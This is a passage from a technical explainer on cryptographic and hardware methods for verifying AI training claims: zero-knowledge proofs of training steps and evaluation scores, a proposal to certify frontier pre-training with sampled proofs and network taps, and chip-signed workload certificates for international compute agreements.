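The formulas also give values when `s` and `t` are not 0 or 1, and the verifier uses those values to catch lies. In the first round, the developer adds up the products for `t = 0` and `t = 1`, leaving `s` open:

`A(s) = (1 + 2s)(2 + s) + (2 + 2s)(5 + s) = 12 + 17s + 4s²`

The verifier checks that `A(0) + A(1) = 12 + 33 = 45`. It then picks a random value for `s`, say 3, and calculates `A(3) = 99`. In the second round, the developer sets `s` to 3 and leaves `t` open:

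`B(t) = (7 + t)(5 + 3t) = 35 + 26t + 3t²`

The verifier checks that `B(0) + B(1) = 35 + 64 = 99`, picks a random `t`, say 5, and calculates `B(5) = 240`. All that remains is to check one product:

`input(3, 5) × weight(3, 5) = 12 × 20 = 240`

The verifier cannot calculate 12 and 20 because the lists are secret, so the developer opens its commitments at that point, which means it proves that the committed lists give those two values there.

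If the developer had claimed that the sum was 46, it would have needed a false formula for `A`, such as `12 + 18s + 4s²`. At `s = 3` this gives 102 instead of 99, so the developer would have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the opening would eventually expose it. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of `s`. In typical systems the verifier chooses `s` from a range whose size is a number of about 77 digits, so the developer has practically no chance of escaping detection.

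Four products are easy to add up directly, but checking a sum of a million products takes only 20 rounds. The developer adds random masks to its messages so that they don't leak information about the lists. To make a certificate that anyone can check later, the developer replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages.

### Using lookup tables for other operations

Some neural network operations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are hard to write as sums and products. For each such operation, the developer and verifier agree on a public table of correct input and output pairs, which for ReLU would include (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The developer then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

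Suppose the pairs in the table are encoded as the numbers 5, 6 and 7, and the developer used 5 twice and 7 once. It commits to those counts, the verifier picks a random number `β`, and both sides of this equation must match:

`1/(β+5) + 1/(β+5) + 1/(β+7) = 2/(β+5) + 0/(β+6) + 1/(β+7)`

If the developer had used an invalid pair encoded as 8, the left side would contain `1/(β+8)`, and the two sides could be equal only for a few values of `β`, whatever the counts were. Both sides are sums, so the verifier can check them with sumcheck.

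### Proofs of every training step

*zkDL* (2023) reported generating proofs in less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, in which the proof for each training step also shows that the previous proof is valid. The verifier therefore has to check only the last proof, which takes about a tenth of a second however long the run was.

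Kaizen was much slower for the developer. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per training iteration. An early version took 22 minutes to prove each iteration, and the published version took about 15, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 iterations would take more than three months.

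*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied step-by-step proofs to much larger language models. It covers only LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million weights, a typical pair of LoRA matrices has only 65,536. The proof still has to cover calculations with the full model, because the updates to the small matrices depend on those calculations.

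Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. That is roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps:

`10,000 × 122 s = 1,220,000 s, or about 14 days`
`10,000 × 249 s = 2,490,000 s, or about 29 days`

These times are for one data-centre GPU. A developer that saved the small matrices after every step could prove different steps on different machines. With 100 GPUs, it could finish in three and a half to seven hours, but the total computation would be the same.

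Verification is also slow. When Xia and colleagues reran VeriLoRA, checking the proof of one step took 12 to 47 seconds, so checking 10,000 separate proofs would take one and a half to five and a half days. The developer would have to combine the proofs, as Kaizen does, to make the certificate practical for ordinary users.

A proof of every training step gives the verifier much stronger evidence than partial replay, because checking it is almost certain to expose even a single false step.

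### Connecting the steps to a data manifest

A proof that the developer trained correctly on a committed dataset is more useful if the commitment also records where the data came from. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) put a hash of each training example in a Merkle tree, together with its source, licence and a record of how the developer prepared it. A separate manifest lists the data sources, the filters, the method of choosing batches and the training settings. The developer can log the hashes of the tree and the manifest before training starts. The proof of each step refers to the manifest's hash, so the developer cannot quietly change a declared setting, such as the learning-rate schedule, during training.

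The developer can choose batches using a public random seed, so the verifier can work out which examples each batch should contain. If the choice is confidential, the developer proves that every example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which ones it picked.

The proofs can also enforce quotas on each pass through the data. Suppose a contract allows at most eight newspaper articles and ten book chapters per pass. If the first batch contains three articles and five chapters, and the second contains four of each, the developer proves:

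`(3, 5) + (4, 4) = (7, 9) ≤ (8, 10)`

Akgül and colleagues report that each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to three and a half days. The combined proof was 4 to 6 MB and took less than a fifth of a second to check. However, Xia and colleagues' comparison lists the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear whether this system is faster than VeriLoRA or was tested on smaller models. The system also replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2–3%.

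If the proofs work as described, they can show that no undeclared data entered the fine-tuning run. Like hardware certificates, they do not show whether the stated licences are genuine or what data the original model was trained on.

### Proving a score on an auditor's test

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by certifying only what the finished model can do. Their protocol has four steps:

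1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights and to the program that will calculate the score.
3. The auditor chooses the test passages and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the score and proves that it is correct.

This order prevents the developer from adjusting the weights to suit the test. The auditor learns the score but does not see the weights.

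The usual score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. In experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor checking a claim of medical training could set the pass mark between the two. An auditor interested in fairness could compare the losses on two groups of texts. A newspaper could ask for the loss on one of its articles, since a very low value suggests that the model memorised it. A high value would not prove that the developer left the article out of the training data.

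Liang and colleagues give these figures for a passage of 512 tokens:

| Model | Committing to weights | Proving the score | Checking the proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion parameters | 138 s | 53 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

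For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the score took 131 seconds. All these figures cover only the operations that Liang and colleagues measured. They timed these separately on artificial data of the right dimensions and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

A serious test would also need many passages. Proving 1,000 of them one after another would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and about a day and a half for the largest. That is still practical for a company releasing a major model, and the developer can reuse its commitment to the weights for later audits.

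### What a test score leaves unproved

The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the certificate does not show which data the developer used, which algorithm it ran, how much computation it spent, or even that the developer trained the model. A company that had copied a competitor's weights could pass the same test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers an outcome, not the training process, but they still compare its speed with Kaizen's. The comparison is misleading because Kaizen proves a much harder statement.

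The commitment is to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so it will not match the file hash in an ordinary model signature. A customer using the model through an online service would need separate proofs that individual answers came from the committed weights.

Someone who reads the certificate later also needs evidence that the auditor chose the passages after the developer committed to the weights. If the developer puts the commitment in a transparency log before the auditor chooses, the log entry dates the commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that certification schemes can fail when their assumptions do not hold.

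### Proving that a model is close to the best possible one

For some simple models, a developer can connect the finished weights to the dataset without proving any training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that the weights are close to the mathematical optimum for the committed data. They point out that a developer who perfectly proves every training step can still influence the finished model by choosing the random seed. A proof of closeness to the optimum limits this influence because it restricts the finished weights directly.

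The method requires a convex problem, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. Suppose the data consists of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is the single number `w` with the smallest average squared distance from them. The best value is their mean, 5, and the slope of the loss is:

`slope = 2 × (w − 5)`

If the developer offers `w` = 5.1, the slope there is 0.2. The slope changes by 2 for every unit of distance, so `w` must be within 0.1 of the optimum. The developer can calculate the slope with one pass through the data, however many steps it took to reach 5.1. Similarly, the size of the statement that Tan and colleagues prove does not depend on the number of training steps.

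This could suit a bank that uses logistic regression, a standard convex model, to assess loan applications. It does not work for language models, whose loss has many separate low points. Some undeclared data could also go undetected, because adding one record to a large dataset may move the optimum by less than the model's permitted distance from it.

### Certificates that users check with their own data

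A hospital might care more about whether a model is valid for its own patients than about which patients the model was trained on. Ngo and Kim (2026) designed a certificate for this kind of validity in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*. They consider algorithms that learn by querying averages, such as the average slope of the loss at the current weights. Each query can depend on the earlier answers.

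The developer publishes the finished model with the answers to all the questions. The hospital reruns the algorithm using those answers and checks each answer against a sample of its own patients. If all the answers are close enough, the model is valid for the hospital's patients, even if the developer trained it on data from very different people.

The hospital needs much less data than the developer did. For `k` questions and a permitted error of `τ`, the amounts grow roughly as follows:

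`developer's sample: √k / τ²`
`user's sample: log k / τ²`

With a million questions, `√k` is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of `k` is about 14, so the user needs roughly 1/70 as much data as the developer if the other factors are equal. The developer needs more because it chooses each question based on what it has already learned from its sample, which makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a real pattern, whereas the user has the complete list of questions before looking at any data.

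For algorithms that make no random choices, this guarantee does not rely on cryptography. However, the certificate reveals every answer, and the user has to do roughly as much computation as the original algorithm. Ngo and Kim found a mathematical barrier to removing that computation in general. For a language model with a billion weights, each step would need a billion answers, one slope per weight, so a run of 10,000 steps would produce 10 trillion answers, or 10 terabytes at one byte each. The approach is therefore more promising for small statistical models.

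### Why proofs take so long

AI chips are fast partly because they calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits, so a chip has to split each multiplication into many smaller ones. Until recently, proof software also did not use the specialised matrix units on these chips.

The developer also has to account for every intermediate result, which normal training can discard. Xia and colleagues report that the proof of one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The developer must then commit to the intermediate results and open the commitments later.

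No single operation accounts for most of the proving time. When Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of the time for 64-token inputs but only 26% for 2,048-token inputs. Opening the commitments to the original weights took about 11.5 seconds in both cases, while the work on intermediate results grew. A developer could therefore reduce the proving time per token by packing short training examples into longer inputs.

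### The machines a proving service would need

Memory determines whether a proof is possible on a given machine at all. Xia and colleagues measured these requirements for one VeriLoRA step:

| Parameters | Input length | Proving time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 38 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion | 512 tokens | 76 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.9 GB |
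| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 45 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion | 512 tokens | 95 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 56.2 GB |

A service that certified fine-tuning at this scale would need GPUs with 80 GB of memory for the longest inputs. Some proof software also needs a lot of RAM. DeepProve, which proves a model's answers instead of its training, used 260 GB for a model with only 270 million parameters and an input of 1,024 tokens.

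Engineers have designed special chips for zero-knowledge proofs, some reportedly several hundred times as fast as ordinary processors. Only three of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tested on neural networks, and all three tests used image networks. Speeding up one operation may also do little to speed up the whole proof. A system called Chimera made sumcheck almost eight times as fast, but the complete proof at most 1.64 times as fast, because commitments became the bottleneck. A chip built for today's methods could also become obsolete when cryptographers switch to better ones.

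Long-term security could also influence the choice of hardware. VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT use commitments based on elliptic curves, which are more vulnerable to attack by quantum computers than hash-based commitments. In Xia and colleagues' test on one block of a language model, a hash-based version generated and checked its proof faster, but the proof was about seven times as large. They found no hash-based system that could prove a whole large language model.

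A developer could reduce the computation by committing to every step during training but proving only a random sample. At the proving speeds reported in VeriLoRA, proving 1% of a 10,000-step run would take three and a half to seven hours on one GPU. The verifier would choose the sample after the developer had committed to the run, and would not have to trust a signing program on the developer's machine. As with replay, a 1% sample would probably miss a single false step.

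Saving enough information to prove any step on demand slows training and takes up storage. Xia and colleagues cite figures from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which uses an enclave for the later checks. Its method of recording the run slowed training by 11–36%, and for a model with 14 billion parameters it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs, but it is still unclear how far the overhead of recording can be reduced and how much of the run the developer must store.

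## A proposal to certify frontier pre-training in zero knowledge

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe how a developer could certify the pre-training of much larger models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The developer would commit to every training step but prove only a sample of them. The paper reports measurements of a few components, but nobody has built the whole system, and most of the main figures are estimates.

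The proposal covers pre-training because it takes the largest single block of computation and every fine-tuned model descends from it. The main example is a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million.

### The dispute over a 500,000-fold overhead

According to Peigné and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) judges that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times to training and would not keep the model's architecture secret. Peigné and colleagues agree that this is true of existing systems, but they estimate that their proposed design would add only 2–10% overhead for the developer.

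However, the 2–10% is for a run that goes almost entirely unproved. Proving all of it their way would take far more than 500,000 times the original computation. The unit of cost is a constraint, one equation that the proof has to satisfy. Peigné and colleagues assume about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, and a GPU that can prove a million constraints per second. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ pairs of a multiplication and an addition:

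`1.9 × 10²⁵ × 90 = 1.7 × 10²⁷ constraints`
`1.7 × 10²⁷ / 10⁶ per second = 1.7 × 10²¹ GPU-seconds`

Training took roughly 10 million GPU-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, so a complete proof would take almost 50 billion times as long. The saving comes from sampling, so the dispute is mostly about whether a sample is good enough evidence.

### Commitments before training

Before training starts, the developer publishes a single commitment to the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights:

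`commitment = H(H(specification), dataset root, initial-weights root)`

The specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It gives the sizes of the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, the random seeds and the rule for picking each batch. The auditor sees only its hash. A public checking program reads the specification privately on the developer's side while the developer makes the proof. An outsider could work out the number of layers and the model's rough size, but not the rest of the architecture.

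The checking program in this proposal accepts only a fixed list of operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention. This gives a developer much less room to hide training data in the code than in Atlas, where the hash of a secret program reveals little about what the program does.

The proofs do not show that the initial weights were random, a weakness that Peigné and colleagues leave to a later version of the protocol. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the initial weights from a hash of the dataset might fix it.

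### Records made during the run

At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer, including the layer's input and output. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Peigné and colleagues expect about 35 GB of data to hash per step. They estimate that the hashing would take 300–450 milliseconds and run in the background during a step that lasts about a second. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain like the one in Training Witnesses.

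The design uses a hash function called Poseidon, which takes little computation to check inside a zero-knowledge proof but is slow to run on ordinary hardware. Peigné and colleagues put its speed on commercial network processors at under 1 GB per second, so their assumption that a GPU can hash 80–120 GB per second while training a model needs testing.

The developer produces all these hashes, so on their own they could describe a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor attaches a recording device called a network tap to the cables between the machines. The tap hashes the messages that pass through it. When one machine calculates a layer's output and sends it to another, the proof must show that the same number appears both in the developer's hashed output and at the right place in the message the tap recorded.

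Until suitable taps exist, developers could use network cards that sign reports about their own software, but verifiers would have to trust the card manufacturer. Neither device can capture messages between GPUs inside the same machine. The security analysis assumes that the developer has not compromised the tap.

The developer keeps recent copies of the weights so that it can repeat a step when the auditor asks:

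`405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 GB`
`100 snapshots × 810 GB = 81,000 GB = 81 TB`

A large cluster can easily store 81 TB, but that holds only 100 snapshots, or 0.1% of a 100,000-step run. Keeping a snapshot of every step would take 81,000 TB. The auditor must therefore either choose steps before the developer deletes their weights or have the developer recreate the weights exactly from occasional checkpoints. The 81 TB also excludes the optimizer state, which the developer needs to repeat a weight update. If the developer cannot produce the data for a selected step, the auditor has to reject the run. If the auditor chose another step instead, the developer could claim to have lost the data for any step that might expose cheating.

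### Proving the arithmetic that GPUs perform

The six proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured all use whole or fixed-point numbers, so the systems' results would not match hashes the GPUs made during training. Peigné and colleagues therefore want to prove the floating-point arithmetic itself.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent. To prove a multiplication, the developer proves that it multiplied the fractions and added the exponents:

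`(1.5 × 2³) × (1.25 × 2⁻¹) = (1.5 × 1.25) × 2^(3 − 1) = 1.875 × 2²`

It then proves that the GPU rounded the result correctly. This and the addition that follows take the estimated 90 constraints, although the true figure could be between 50 and 150. *ZKBoost* (2026) notes that researchers showed in 2022 how to prove standard floating-point arithmetic, but that each operation takes orders of magnitude more work to prove than a fixed-point one.

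Rounding also rules out sumcheck in its usual form, because regrouping a long sum can change the rounded answer. The checking program has to recalculate individual entries of each matrix product instead. Checking all of them would take far too much computation, so the auditor has to sample entries within a step as well as steps within the run.

*Sable* (2026), a system for proving a model's answers, takes the opposite approach. It defines an exact whole-number version of the model and requires the server to run it. To do the same for training, a developer would have to train with whole numbers. Peigné and colleagues agree that this would allow checks that take much less computation, but say that no frontier developer currently does all its pre-training that way.

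### How the auditor checks a sampled step

Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the developer's chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer cannot predict the selection, and the commitment prevents the auditor from changing it.

The developer repeats each selected step on its own GPUs and gives the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program is the public checker, which checks that the values match the published hashes, recalculates the selected entries and compares the results.

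By default, the auditor selects 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is:

`0.99^4605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰`

This number applies only to an error that affects 1% of the entries in a product the auditor has chosen to check. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has about 34 million entries. If only one were wrong, the auditor would have about a 0.014% chance of selecting it.

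The auditor also has to select a bad step to catch it. If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing every bad one is `0.99^1000`, or about 0.004%. If only one step in 100,000 is bad, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it with the same 1,000 checks.

Peigné and colleagues suggest this mix of checks for a 100,000-step run:

| What the proof covers | Number of proofs | Cost of each | Total |
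|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget, but this mix includes only 10 full steps. Proving 1,000 full steps, as in the calculation above, would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget. The 10,000 cheap checks would almost certainly expose a developer that had falsified most of the operations in 1% of the steps, but one that had falsified a single operation in one layer would probably go undetected.

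These prices are also for a step that processes 2,048 tokens. Large runs process millions of tokens per step, spread over many GPUs, so the auditor would have to either sample among the GPUs too or pay more.

The developer can combine all the proofs into a single proof of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds. Anyone could check the final certificate, but they would have to trust that the auditor installed the tap properly and kept the seed secret.

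### Genesis proofs, step proofs and ex-ante attestations

The developer would issue three certificates during a run. The first is a **genesis proof**. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains the initial weights on them for one step. The developer then proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the step followed the specification. This connects the dataset commitment to a real computation, but it does not cover later steps.

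A **step proof** covers a training step that the auditor selects. It shows that the selected calculations were correct and that the new weights follow from the old ones. If every step had such a proof, the proofs would form an unbroken chain from the initial weights to the finished model, but in practice the auditor checks only some of the steps.

An **ex-ante attestation** is a promise that the developer publishes before training and that the later proofs enforce. A developer could promise to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of data that a public classifier flags below a limit. It could also promise to stay under a ceiling on computation, such as a legal threshold. Each step proof then includes a running total:

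`new total = old total + computation in this step`
`new total ≤ ceiling`

Suppose each step takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations and the developer has committed to a ceiling of 4 × 10²⁵:

| Step | Running total | Under the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 105,263 | 3.99999 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 105,264 | 4.00003 × 10²⁵ | No |

The developer cannot produce a valid proof for step 105,264. For the steps that nobody proves, the total depends on the specification and the number of entries in the chain, so a dishonest developer would try to understate one or the other. Peigné and colleagues explain how an auditor would notice:

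- If the model is larger than declared, its weights will not fit the declared Merkle tree, or the tap will record too much traffic.
- If the developer runs extra steps, the tap will count more rounds of messages than the chain has entries.
- If the developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the batches will come from outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. For 10% more data, the auditor would need 49 checks.

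These checks would cost only $15,000–25,000 by the proposal's estimate, which makes a ceiling on computation the most promising use of the design. But the proposal's list omits secretly trained initial weights. A developer could spend 10²⁶ operations on an unrecorded run, use the result as its initial weights, and truthfully certify that the declared run stayed under 10²⁵.

### The cost of exact reproducibility

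Most of the estimated overhead comes from making training deterministic:

| Source of overhead | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Proofs | about 0.33% |
| Storing weights | under 0.1% |
| Total | about 2–10% |

The figures for deterministic training come from measurements, but on a much smaller system. Peigné and colleagues trained Llama 7B on eight H100 GPUs in one machine:

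| Input length | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

The slowdown grows with input length because most of it comes from attention, where the deterministic backward calculation takes 23–82% longer. Developers who train on longer inputs could therefore see a slowdown of more than 10%.

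The test also left out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a single matrix operation between GPUs. The best deterministic setting Peigné and colleagues found for it reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64%. They calculate that this could add 6–10% to the time per step, but expect the real effect to be small because GPUs can compute and communicate at the same time. They also propose custom software to remove the loss. If neither the overlap nor the software helped, the total overhead could approach 20%.

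Even deterministic software cannot prevent hardware faults. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of this size. If the auditor selected an affected step, an honest developer could not reproduce its own record. Auditors would need a way to excuse these faults without also excusing deliberate changes disguised as faults, and nobody has yet found one.

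### Whether 36 months is realistic

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. They list 13 open problems and consider three critical: faster deterministic attention, a proof of backpropagation, and a way to match network traffic to computations.

Backpropagation is the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight. Kaizen and VeriLoRA can prove that this was done correctly with fixed-point numbers, but nobody had proved it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the cost estimates. Peigné and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the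 protocol.

Matching the network traffic to the calculation is a difficult engineering problem. NVIDIA's communication software cuts results into pieces, and many messages contain partial sums instead of finished results. The layout also changes with the software's settings. The auditor needs a fixed map from each position in a message to a number in the calculation. This would require either a modified version of NVIDIA's software, an extra program between that software and the network card, or a special mode supported by NVIDIA. Someone also has to build an open, trustworthy tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second.

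Solutions to all three problems would still cover only dense models trained in one data centre. Dense models use all their weights for every token, but many leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. This routing is computed during training, so the specification cannot list it in advance. The developer would have to hash the routing at every step and prove that it was computed correctly.

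For reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated only during training, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds and prove that the model produced each answer. If another model scores the answers, that model needs a certificate too. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks that a simple program can score.

When training spans several data centres, different organisations may control the cables between them. The auditor would need taps at every site and a way to combine their records.

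A demonstration on a modest dense model by 2029 seems plausible. Much less evidence suggests that the system could certify a frontier model by then, because nobody has run the main components together and developers already use training methods that the design does not cover. Peigné and colleagues make their estimate conditional on coordinated progress in cryptography, hardware and machine learning.

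### Progress since June 2026

*Beyond Training* (September 2026), a later review of ways to govern AI models in use, says that zero-knowledge proofs of a frontier model's answers still require research and development because they take too much computation. None of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product.

Proofs of answers are getting faster, however. Xia and colleagues list a result from the company Attestable, which reported proving 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 0.39 seconds per token, roughly 20 times as long, for a 13-billion-parameter model on an older GPU. Peigné and colleagues used zkLLM as their example of the fastest existing system. The newer result suggests that their comparison is out of date, but it does not cover backpropagation.

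Wang has since received a grant to continue the work, according to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). The first goal is to prove limits on the computation used for pre-training. Wang will design the protocols and look for attacks on them, while others build prototypes. According to the proposal, the project is most likely to fail by finding only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

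A competing design would use network taps but check the records by repeating the computation on isolated machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls this its "tentative plan A" and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, in case they mature. Repeating a computation takes much less compute than proving it, but the isolated machines have to handle the developer's secrets, a risk that zero-knowledge proofs would avoid.

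### Computation outside the declared run

A company could certify a small run in one data centre while training a larger model in another, where the auditor has no tap. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that verifiers need evidence that the company's declarations are accurate, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking known data centres for a property that answering users' requests naturally has and frontier training cannot have. A data centre could then show that it was not training a frontier model, and it would not have to reveal what else it was doing. This would also make it harder for a developer to start from secretly trained weights, because the developer would have to train them somewhere that could not provide such evidence.

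## Chip-signed workload certificates for international agreements

A state that has agreed to limit AI training must give rival states a set of certificates that is complete as well as true. If it runs a hundred large jobs and hands over 99 truthful certificates, the missing one may be for the run that broke the agreement. The state therefore can't be allowed to choose which jobs to certify, the way a company can choose which models to certify for its customers.

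The rival can also trust fewer parties. A customer or regulator can often trust the cloud company or the chip maker, but Baker and colleagues assume that a state's chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and developers may all work together to deceive the verifier. The researchers consider only jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects would not be covered.

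### Shavit's proposal for weight snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips themselves keep the record. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in each chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

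Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the hashes of the logged snapshots and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one. The two sides would use a replay method like Proof-of-Learning to check that the transcript leads to that snapshot. A snapshot without a matching transcript would reveal an undeclared run.

Suppose 5% of a country's AI chips took part in a forbidden run and each logged at least one snapshot. If inspectors examine 100 chips, the chance that they miss the run is:

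`0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%`

If only 0.1% of the chips took part in the cheating, the chance of missing it would rise to about 90%. Like random replay, random inspection works best against large-scale cheating.

Shavit assumes that a state will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. Even a moderate risk of discovery may deter such a state. Shavit acknowledges other limits to the proposal. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The system can't detect small training runs, or copies of a forbidden model once somebody has trained it. It also needs a replay test that a government could not fool, which Shavit left as an open problem.

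### How a chip would certify a job

Baker and colleagues propose a certificate for every job instead of occasional snapshots. They rely on secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting system software without an approved signature. The approved software would handle each job as follows:

1. **Declaration.** The developer states whether the job is training or answering users' requests, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. Loading the code counts as declaring it.
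2. **Check of the declaration.** The software compares these labels with the code and with the data moving through the chips. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights.
3. **Check of the rules.** The software tests whether the declared model, data and code comply with the agreement, for instance by verifying a safety evaluation.
4. **Signature.** The chip signs a certificate that links the code and data to the model they produced.

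The software could run the checks itself, or it could sign a log of the job for the verifier to test later, inside an enclave or on a cluster that both sides have secured. Either way, the certificate should identify every chip in the cluster, so that the verifier can see whether any took part without the approved software.

Baker and colleagues cite Mithril Security's work as an existing, limited form of workload certificate. The main difference is that Mithril's AICert is optional for developers, whereas secure boot would make workload certificates compulsory.

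### Four ways to reveal a missing certificate

A developer could still fail to hand over a certificate after a chip had signed it. Baker and colleagues suggest four remedies, which a treaty could combine:

| Remedy | How it reveals a gap | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip keeps a permanent count of its certificates, or the certificates themselves | Storage that the owner cannot reset |
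| Continuously powered memory | The chip keeps the same record in ordinary memory and shows that it has not restarted | An unbroken power supply |
| Compute accounting | The verifier compares the certified computation with the total the chips could have done | A reliable count of chips and their working hours |
| Expiring licences | The chip loses performance unless the verifier confirms receipt of its certificates | Licensing built into every chip |

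If a chip with secure storage reports that it has signed 412 certificates and the developer has submitted only 411, the verifier knows that one is missing, but not what it contains. To stop the developer from reusing an old report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its signed report. Powered memory works the same way, but an ordinary power cut would erase an honest developer's record.

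Of the four remedies, only expiring licences, usually called offline licensing, affect computers the verifier has never found. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence. If a licence lasted 30 days, a developer that withheld a certificate would have working chips for a month at most. Chips in a secret data centre would also stop working when their licences expired.

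The main objection to these licences is that they give a foreign authority the power to disable a state's chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to reject such a system. One compromise is to require several governments to approve any refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest another, in which a state issues its own licences from a known set of chips and the verifier can watch the requests, which preserves the evidence, but cannot block them. This seems much easier for a major power to accept.

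### Accounting for 7.2 million chip-hours

Compute accounting needs no change to the chip's memory or licensing, but its result is an estimate. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, and the verifier examines a 30-day month:

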